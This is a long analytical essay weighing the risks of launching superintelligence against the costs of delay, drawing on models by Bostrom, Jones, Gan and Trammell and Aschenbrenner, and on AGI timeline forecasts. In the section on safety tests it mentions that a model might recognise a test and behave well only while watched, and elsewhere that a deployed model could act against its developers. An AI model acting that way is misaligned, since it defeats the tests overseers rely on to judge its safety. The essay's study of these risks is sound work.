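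Income has a similar effect in Jones's model. With a gamma of 2 and growth of 10%, the cutoff is 4.9% for an average American, 10% for someone who consumes half as much, and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice as much. By this reasoning, the people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, since most of them are very rich. But they may also expect more profit and fame than anyone else, which the model leaves out.

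The equation doesn't work for the poorest people. It implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead, yet billions of people live on less and clearly want to go on living. The figures show that poorer people have more to gain from growth, but not how much risk a poor farmer would accept.

Both models also assume that everyone shares the benefits. If only one person in ten received Bostrom's 1,400 years and the others gained nothing, average life expectancy would rise to 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would risk death for no benefit, so the average is a poor guide to whether the gamble is fair. The poor and sick are the most likely to miss out on an expensive treatment.

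### Would anyone live for 1,400 years?

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption about what superintelligence could do, and no trial or treatment supports it. Bostrom calls it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and suicides, which cause most deaths among healthy young people in rich countries. But the figure requires a treatment that fully reverses ageing and reaches the whole world before many of today's people die. Amodei's much less ambitious forecast, a lifespan of about 150 years, would give a 33-year-old about 117 more years and a break-even risk of 66%.

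The exact number of years makes little difference to the break-even risk, which is above 50% whenever AI more than doubles the time people have left. Going from 1,400 years to 2,800 adds less than two percentage points. How people value the extra time matters much more. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If someone thinks no lifespan is worth more than twice the 40 years they already expect, their break-even risk can't exceed 50%.

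In his later models, Bostrom assumes that extra years of life lose value slowly. He uses a gamma of 0.26 for the rate of decline, applied here to length of life instead of consumption. Without discounting, a person with that gamma and 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and a little over 100 more years of life. How many people would actually accept is an open question, which neither intuition nor a formula fitted to ordinary lifespans can settle.

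Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life of about 70 years is complete and that more adds little. He replies that people understandably don't want much more of old age when it often means illness, loneliness and loss of independence, but that they might feel very differently if their health were restored and their friends also lived on. This is persuasive about the years just after 70, but weaker as evidence about the years after 700, since no one has lived that long.

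### Now or never

Passing a break-even test shows that launching AI now is better than never having it, but not that it is better than launching later. Suppose the risk today is 50%, so that launching gives the average person an expected 700 more years. Ten years of safety work might halve the risk to 25%. About a fifth of people would die during the wait, at Bostrom's death rate, but the average expectation would still rise to about 827 years. In that case, launching today would be a mistake, even though a 50% risk is well below the 97% that the break-even test allows.

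Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that his cutoffs apply only then. Bostrom models the timing in detail. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer gives Bostrom deniability, because readers will take away a case for speed, but if anyone attacks it, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what follows from one assumption.

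Philosophers often work this way, and the paper includes the caveats. But its abstract states without qualification that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette. A policymaker who read only the abstract could easily miss how much this comparison depends on leaving out future generations.

Other ways of living longer would also weaken the case for taking the risk. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would make it better for existing people to wait longer. He thinks longevity medicine has progressed slowly and few people want to be frozen. If medicine raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 100, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 23%.

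### When the loss outweighs the gain

In the earlier example, the chance of disaster was 25% if powerful AI arrived. At that risk, the loss outweighs the gain if gamma is 2 or more and AI makes people richer without making them live much longer. The loss also outweighs the gain if AI adds only 20 years to life and people discount the future at 3%. The gain outweighs the loss if only people now alive matter, AI would extend their lives several times over, and they value later years nearly as much as the years just ahead.

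A 1% risk is acceptable under every cutoff in the table of Jones's results, but the loss can still outweigh the benefits if people give more weight to the future. With a gamma of 3, infinite consumption and no gain in lifespan, discounting the future less lowers Jones's cutoff from 2.6% to 0.9%, and the cutoff approaches zero if later years count almost as much as this one. In Bostrom's model, a 1% risk becomes too high once there are about 1,700 future people, who would live ordinary lives without AI, for each person alive today. Someone who expects that many future people should refuse a 1% risk if the same benefits could come later and more safely.

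## What does delay cost, and what does it buy?

Most people who want to slow AI down would rather have it later and more safely than never have it. A break-even risk such as Bostrom's 97% isn't enough to decide whether to wait. They also need to know what is lost in a year of waiting and how much that year reduces the danger. The loss depends so heavily on whose lives count that two people who agree on every fact about AI can prefer launch dates thirty years apart.

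### Ten trillion lives a second

The largest estimate of the loss from delay comes from one of the best-known arguments for caution, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

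Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reaching them a few years late loses only a tiny fraction of what humanity could have, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Writers now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from delay, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

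The argument depends on people caring about possible lives as much as actual ones, however far in the future they are. Bostrom thought it would still hold with some discounting of the future, but at a discount rate of just 0.1% a year, a future with constant yearly value is worth only a thousand times that value. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies ten years of delay instead of ten million.

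Someone who cares only about existing people has a stronger reason to hurry, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom said so in the same paper, and his 2026 paper works out that case in detail. The 2026 paper is therefore less of a break with his earlier views than Häggström's criticism suggests.

### State risk and step risk

The ten-million-year figure counts only the time lost by waiting and leaves out the chance that humanity dies out in some other way during the wait. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished state risk, which grows the longer people stay in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which they incur once by moving to a new situation. Living in a world with nuclear weapons is a state risk, because each year brings another chance of war. Launching superintelligence is mainly a step risk.

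AI can also involve both state risk and step risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains that a model in use has more chances to act against its developers the longer it runs, which is a state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds step risk, which depends on how far AI advances and not on how fast. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the step safer.

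This increases the loss from delay on the impersonal view. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a year's delay carries an expected loss of a thousandth of the future's value. That is a million times the one-in-a-billion loss from settling the stars a year late.

### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder published a simple model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom summarises in his 2026 paper. To reach a good future, people have to survive until the launch, and then the launch has to succeed. Each year of waiting lowers the first chance and raises the second. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows faster, in proportion, than the chance of surviving until launch shrinks. The best moment to launch is therefore when

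(yearly gain in the chance of success) ÷ (chance of success) = background hazard.

Suppose launching today has a 50% risk of disaster, and safety work lowers that risk by a steady 10% a year. If h is the background hazard, then under the rule, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to h ÷ (0.1 + h). The rule ignores the value of the years before launch and counts only whether people reach the years after it.

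| What could go wrong while waiting | Hazard per year | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Ordinary death, at today's actual rate | 0.8% | 7% | 19 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Extinction from natural causes only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 107 years |

Someone who cares about the survival of people alive today would launch after nine years. By then the average person has an 80% chance of still being alive, and the launch has an 80% chance of success, so the combined chance is 64%. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity would wait 39 years, when the combined chance for the species is 95%. But a 39-year wait gives the average person alive today only a 37% chance of survival, which is worse than launching immediately at a 50% risk. These two people have the same beliefs about AI, so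 no further research on its dangers would make them agree on a date.

The 2.5% hazard overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, which assumes a 20-year-old is as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old. In fact, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.8% of the population. That rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait for living people in this example is between 9 and 19 years.

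The 0.1% figure is also a guess. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, so nearly all of the 0.1% has to come from dangers that people create. The date is not very sensitive to this figure, since each tenfold cut in the hazard adds about 23 years to the wait. It matters more whether safety work could keep lowering the risk by 10% a year for four decades. If progress stopped once the risk had fallen to 5%, there would be no benefit in waiting longer.

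The rule also shows how one government's interests can differ from humanity's. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of losing everything in a war should, for its own sake, launch once the risk falls to about 9%. Humanity would do better to wait until the risk is near 1%. Suppose the risk is 15% and researchers publish a method that cuts it to 8%. The government now has reason to launch at once, so a real improvement in safety could leave humanity facing an 8% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

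### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom's 2026 models count the years people live before launch as well as those after it. The first of them uses the same life expectancies as his break-even test. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The formula gives these waits:

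| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are in the middle of each column or near its top. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, a 50% risk falls to about 1% in less than two years, and further waiting can remove little more. If it removes only 1% a year, ten years of waiting would cut a 50% risk to 45%, while at Bostrom's death rate more than a fifth of people would die. Waits are longer at rates between these because the work takes years but reduces the risk fast enough to justify waiting.

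The claim that alignment research is getting nowhere is a weak argument for delay. If the research is hopeless, waiting achieves nothing for the people now alive, unless the risk is so high that they should never launch the AI at all. The case for a long delay is strongest when the danger is very high and the research is making moderate progress.

Discounting the future normally lengthens the best delay, because the centuries of life that a successful launch might bring count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3.

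But if life after launch is much better as well as longer, impatient people also want that better life to start sooner. If it is twice as good, the best wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it. Even if life after launch were infinitely better, the best wait would still be about three and a half years, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. The waits are somewhat longer in Bostrom's models where extra years lose value.

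### Hurry first, then pause

Progress in AI safety may be uneven. Bostrom expects moderate progress before human-level AI exists, because researchers must work with weaker systems without knowing how the human-level system will work. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, a return to roughly the original moderate pace for several years, and very slow progress after that.

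Suppose the risk is 30%. Six months of work on weaker systems, cutting the risk by 10% a year, would lower it to 28.5%. If a later six-month pause to work on the real system would halve the risk to 15%, it would reduce the risk by ten times as much for the same number of deaths. But the later pause also stops being worthwhile fairly soon. With a 2.5% death rate, a further delay at a 20% risk helps living people only if the risk is falling by more than 10% a year, and at a 5% risk, by more than 47% a year.

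In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after human-level AI becomes available lasts from a few months to a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach that point, they should often speed up, so that the rapid safety work starts sooner. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström complains that the paper argues for speed. That describes only the first half of the slogan, but the first half is much easier to follow. A company can speed up alone, whereas the pause would come when the commercial and military rewards of launching were greatest. If nobody can pause then, hurrying to that point means launching a more dangerous system earlier.

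The best length for a pause also depends on whether the world becomes more or less deadly during it. A shorter pause would be better if systems close to human level made biological weapons easier to build or helped start a war, while a medical breakthrough could justify a longer one. Bostrom imagines that doctors expect to cut the rate of ageing-related decline by 90% within five years. After that, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with a smaller risk of dying than they now face in ten.

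In the analysis so far, the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds a model with safety tests, in which the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered the risk by a further fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. Under the best plan, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than setting a launch date in advance.

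Developers would learn a lot from even a crude test like this. Before any test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50%. A single pass lowers it to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%, partly because the seven values lie so far apart. The test is bad at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one, and that difference could decide whether to launch. It also works only if a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Christiano warns that models sometimes learn to hide bad behaviour. A system that recognised a test and behaved well during it would pass however dangerous it was, so developers would learn nothing from the pass.

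A pause could also last too long, a risk Bostrom compares to standing beside cold water and putting off a swim. Ordinary discounting would explain that hesitation only if the swimmer discounted the future at about 50% a minute. People in charge of AI might also decide "not today" each time the launch date arrived. Even if each of them were consistent over time, the old and the sick might never be among those deciding, and each new group of healthy leaders could have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

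### Learn first, then catch up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a different view of timing in a working paper dated November 2026. The paper models the period between an AI that can do all software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The danger starts small, and three-quarters of it comes in the last three months. By the end, one more month at the same level of danger would carry a risk of about 70%.

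A laboratory in the model divides its computing power between customers (45%), research on more capable AI (50%) and safety research (5%). Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later system. If S is the stock of knowledge, the danger in any month is

(state risk + step risk) × e^(−S).

With the usual 5% of computing power, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Giving safety research all the computing power makes it progress only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

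Gan calls the main policy "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops improving its AI and uses all its computing power for safety research. Then it follows the original 18-month path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, assuming it doubles every six months, so research to improve the AI that would have needed half of that power without the pause now needs only an eighth. The laboratory uses the rest for safety research and serves no customers until month 30.

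This lowers the risk of catastrophe to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate, the lowest level at which the policy still keeps the monthly danger under a fixed ceiling. At the central estimate, the risk is 2% under this policy and 75% at full speed. Customers get no AI services for two and a half years, but this loses just 13% of the value of five years of services, because AI services in the model become far more valuable towards the end. A gentler version, with seven and a half months of learning and some service to customers afterwards, loses about 4% of that value and leaves an 8% risk at the central estimate.

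Early months of delay are worth the most in this scenario. Gan values a month's pause as

(share of later danger that a month of research removes) × (danger still ahead) − (danger from the current model).

A one-month pause at the start lowers the overall risk from 75% to about 72%, even with safety research at its usual share, because the current model is nearly harmless and all the danger is still to come. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 a one-month pause raises the risk. By then the existing model is dangerous to keep running, and new knowledge can prevent little of the remaining danger.

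### Why the two papers disagree about when to pause

Bostrom expects safety research to become much more productive once people have the real system. In the basic scenario, Gan assumes that the productivity of safety research stays constant and that everything researchers learn from weaker models still works on stronger ones. Gan then drops these assumptions and tests a 12-month pause in which the laboratory shifts its capability research to safety.

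| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A tripling of productivity is not enough to justify waiting if early knowledge keeps its value. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9, but pausing immediately instead adds only three percentage points of risk. Tripling may be milder than the burst of progress Bostrom has in mind. Still, a developer unsure which assumptions are right loses little by pausing early, at least in these four cases.

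The models also differ on when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom's models have a single launch, and developers can build and study the system at no risk until they deploy it. In Gan's model, running and improving AI is dangerous from the start. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for Gan's model because it happened before any launch.

Gan and Bostrom disagree less in practice than the slogans suggest, though. Gan measures time from the point when AI can already do all software engineering, which Bostrom would probably place shortly before human-level AI. A pause at that point would be early on Gan's timeline but fairly late on Bostrom's, and neither paper argues for stopping years before such systems exist.

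Gan's numbers are judgments, not measurements. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that strict regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be, which gave the 8.3% a month. The model therefore isn't evidence that a year's pause would help, but if that assumption is right, it can show which use of the year would help most.

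Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. To meet Gan's ceiling, safety knowledge has to cut the final system's danger by a factor of 57. At the central estimate of research productivity, this takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. If research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, but a rival could catch up after 30 in this scenario.

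The starting risk matters less than one might expect. A year's pause loses at most the 62 million people who die in that year, some of whom AI might have saved. If the pause cuts the risk by about five-eighths, as it does in the AI Futures Project's example when danger is measured as a cumulative hazard, it saves more lives than that in expectation whenever the risk at full speed is above about 1.2%. So even someone who thinks the danger is 5% and cares only about people now alive should want a pause that works this well. If the pause reduces the risk by only a twentieth as much, the starting risk has to be nearly 25% for the expected lives saved to exceed 62 million.

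Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits research on more capable AI, so that the 18 months stretch to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory runs dangerous models for longer. A complete pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but only because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. If rapid advances are dangerous, this faster passage could do harm instead. Bostrom also lists the concern that computing power might build up during a pause and cause an explosive advance when it ends.

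### Can faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this effect into a general argument for speed. They suppose that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends on the level of technology. Some levels are dangerous, perhaps because people can make new pathogens before they can detect or treat them. The total danger is then the sum, over all levels, of

(danger per year at that level) × (years spent there).

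Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each level of technology. If a dangerous period carries a 1% chance of extinction each year and lasts 50 years, people have a 61% chance of surviving it. Moving twice as fast shortens the period to 25 years and raises the chance to 78%. If the danger never fades, extinction is certain at any speed, so moving faster loses nothing. Stopping is the worst choice because people stay at a dangerous level forever. Even going back to the technology of 1924 would only make them live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

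Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger eventually fades because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they give up a growing share of their income for safety, for the same reason that Jones's richer Americans accept less risk. Danger therefore rises with technology at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also used to describe pollution. Faster growth brings the safer, richer period forward. People who expect a richer future also have more to protect, so they take more care now.

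The philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that the present danger is temporary, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his work. He objected that an earlier draft tied the danger to how much people consume, when new technology seems to cause the worst risks. In the 2024 version, the danger depends on technology as well as policy, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection. The argument still requires governments to respond sensibly to the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that bad enough policy can make faster growth more dangerous.

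The argument also works only if everything speeds up together. In their example, technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while protective policies improve only as time passes. Speeding up the technology alone can then lower the chance of survival to zero. People who want to slow AI fear something similar, because laws, treaties and experiments on AI systems take time that faster AI development might not leave. Someone can accept the argument for economic growth in general and still want AI to advance more slowly while vaccines and safety research go faster.

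Step risk weakens the case further. If each new technology carries a fixed danger when people first try it, faster progress brings the danger forward without changing its size. If running many risky experiments at once is worse than running them one after another, faster progress increases the danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from a newer version of the paper that accepts this but adds that the safest rate of growth is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of that later work that the safest rate "may easily be high".

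Binder's rule already counts protection from other dangers as a reason to launch superintelligence sooner, since those dangers are the reason to stop waiting. In the example where safety work lowers the risk of launching by 10% a year, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other dangers justifies launching at a risk of about 1%. To justify launching at a 20% risk, that chance would have to be 2.5% a year, or more than one in five each decade.

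## If nobody knows when it will arrive, should preparation start now?

The models of delay start when developers can launch human-level AI, or nearly can. Most preparation has to begin earlier, before anyone knows the date. Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, so they can't establish that date.

### From 2027 to 2050

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers during 2027. At the other end of the range, the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts.

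Other forecasts lie in between. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the date with even odds was 2033 in early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By late July it was October 2032. The philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 in *Broad Timelines* in March and had not changed his mind when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in August.

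These dates are for different things.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date of forecast | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | November 2026 | About the end of 2027 (35–65% before 2028) |
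| Metaculus | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on academic and coding questions, and assembles a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress | August 2026 | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI that outperforms a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

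Different definitions explain part of the gap. Metaculus requires a robot that can build things, and the AI Futures Project does not. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the expert panel's, and the two dates are more than twenty years apart. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for a date assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is only about a 40% chance without it (0.8 × 50%), so the experts' date would be later still if the assumption were dropped.

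Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will know in a year's time whether that prediction came true.

### Which way the dates have moved

In 2020, Metaculus users thought AGI was about fifty years away. By 2022, they gave it even odds of arriving by 2041, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

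The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier figures are harder to compare because the question was different and very few experts answered it. In its 2022 tournament, the institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this about a 20% chance and experts about 45%. The superforecasters' median date is now 2047, if AGI comes before 2100, so they seem to expect it much sooner than they did, while the experts' views seem to have hardly changed.

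The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from early 2025, described AI overtaking people in 2027. In February 2026 the project judged that progress had been only two-thirds as fast as it had expected, and moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

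The latest change came mainly from one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. But METR said it would not be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation puts AI's effect between 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress in November no more than one version of the group's model assumes it did in May 2026.

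Individual forecasters are also very unsure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), Eli Lifland gives a 10% chance that AI that replaces software engineers will arrive by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI comes between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks most people should have a similarly broad forecast, because well-informed experts disagree and nobody has good grounds to ignore most of them.

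Recent progress is a good reason to give less weight to the latest predicted dates for human-level AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Nearly everyone had expected slower progress, and superforecasters underestimated it the most. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. However, 18 months of fast progress can't show whether the last obstacles to human-level AI will take one year or twenty to overcome.

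### Is it too soon to worry?

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The comparison suggests two reasons not to worry, that the problem is very far in the future and that people would see it coming for generations and could deal with it as it developed.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that the Mars analogy appeals to the intuition that nobody would even try to move billions of people there, whereas people are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

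Russell's version is better because people are trying to build human-level AI, but it makes preparation look easier than it is. Everyone knows that settlers on Mars would need air, and engineers can test the equipment on Earth. AI researchers, however, disagree about what would make a superintelligent system safe. The analogy therefore supports preparing in general, but it doesn't show that any particular preparation would work.

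Ng's comparison has also become less apt over time. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who noticed that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of AGI for 30 years, and perhaps no AGI this century. Many people who defend long timelines now mean 10 or 20 years. They can still say it is too soon to prepare, but only if they think preparation will take much less time than that.

Russell argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. The latest safe starting date is the date of arrival minus the longest time preparation might take. If deflecting the asteroid could take from 10 to 40 years, people would have to start by 2029 to be sure of finishing, even though 2059 might turn out to be early enough.

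This shows that a distant danger can require immediate work. But the asteroid has a known date and path, and the asteroid itself does not change, so a method that could deflect it in 2030 would still be the right method in 2069. AI systems may change so much that early safety work no longer applies to them.

Ord's comparison with a volcano fits the question of dates better. A mayor told that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the experts also think it may not erupt. Ord says that ministers, likewise, can't just pick whichever AI forecast they like best from the credible range.

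He also argues that people can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are imminent. The November forecast is some evidence for this. If the AI Futures Project is now right about 2027, its forecasters became confident of it only about a year in advance, which is far too late to begin anything that takes five years.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the predictions that failed

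Russell also replies with the story of Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. A missing idea can turn up at any time, so "We still lack several basic ideas" is a weak argument that human-level AI must be decades away.

The story is less useful as a guide to how often this happens. People remember it because Szilard was right, and they rarely retell the many cases in which an expert dismissed something and nothing followed. Nuclear physicists have also erred in the other direction. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, but more than seventy years later no power station runs on fusion.

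Many predictions about AI have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, and by September it had settled five of them. The only correct one was that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and prominent predictions tend to be bold. For both reasons, the ledger's results are compatible with Todd's finding that most forecasters expected too little.

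Getting the date wrong matters less for long preparations than for bets. The ledger lists Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a failure, but according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. Someone who had begun a five-year programme because of his prediction would still have been glad to start early. But a hospital that had stopped training radiologists because of Hinton's prediction would now be short of them.

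Szilard's idea also took nine years to become a machine. Physicists first had to discover the fission of uranium, which they did in 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. If the last idea needed for human-level AI came tomorrow, building it might take a similar time. But it could also be much faster, because a new idea in software could run on computers that companies already have.

### When is early work worth most?

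These comparisons don't show what kind of work people should do first. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and may later find that another risk mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

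Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. If a group is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction prevents more wasted effort than a late one. Someone who takes a degree at 20 can use that training for longer than someone who takes it at 50. Early work can also increase the amount of later work, by raising money or recruiting people. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.

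Some tasks also have to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If making AI safe needs a long chain of discoveries, each depending on the one before, then ten times as many researchers in the last year can't replace ten years of work. Ord was least certain of this reason. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

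He concluded that the decade after 2014 should be spent mainly on choosing a direction, training and recruiting, with more of the specialised research left for later decades. Research could still be worth doing early if it showed whether a danger was real, or made the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. In a survey of experts at the time, the median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

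Much of this advice depends on how long people have. If recruitment makes a movement grow by 20% a year, one hour of work becomes about two and a half hours after five years and about a hundred after 25. The recruits also have to stop recruiting at some point and do the research. People who followed Ord's plan would have had about three years for research if AI comes in 2027, and more than 25 if it comes in 2050.

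The distinction between flexible and specific work is more robust. Money, trained people and political influence remain useful even if the danger differs from what people expected. A detailed technical solution may not be, and a law aimed at the wrong danger can do harm.

### Extra weight for an early arrival

A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more of the specific research right away. If AI comes early, only those working on safety now can help, whereas if it comes late, many people will have had decades to work on it.

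His model compares an extra unit of work on two cases: AI arrives within 20 years, or it arrives in the 50 years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra hour is worth less when people have already done many. The value of a little extra work is proportional to

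(chance of that case) × (relevance of today's work) ÷ (total work done before AI arrives).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, supplied estimates. In their median answers, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and the late case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these three ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. By these estimates, extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late arrival, although early arrival was much less likely.

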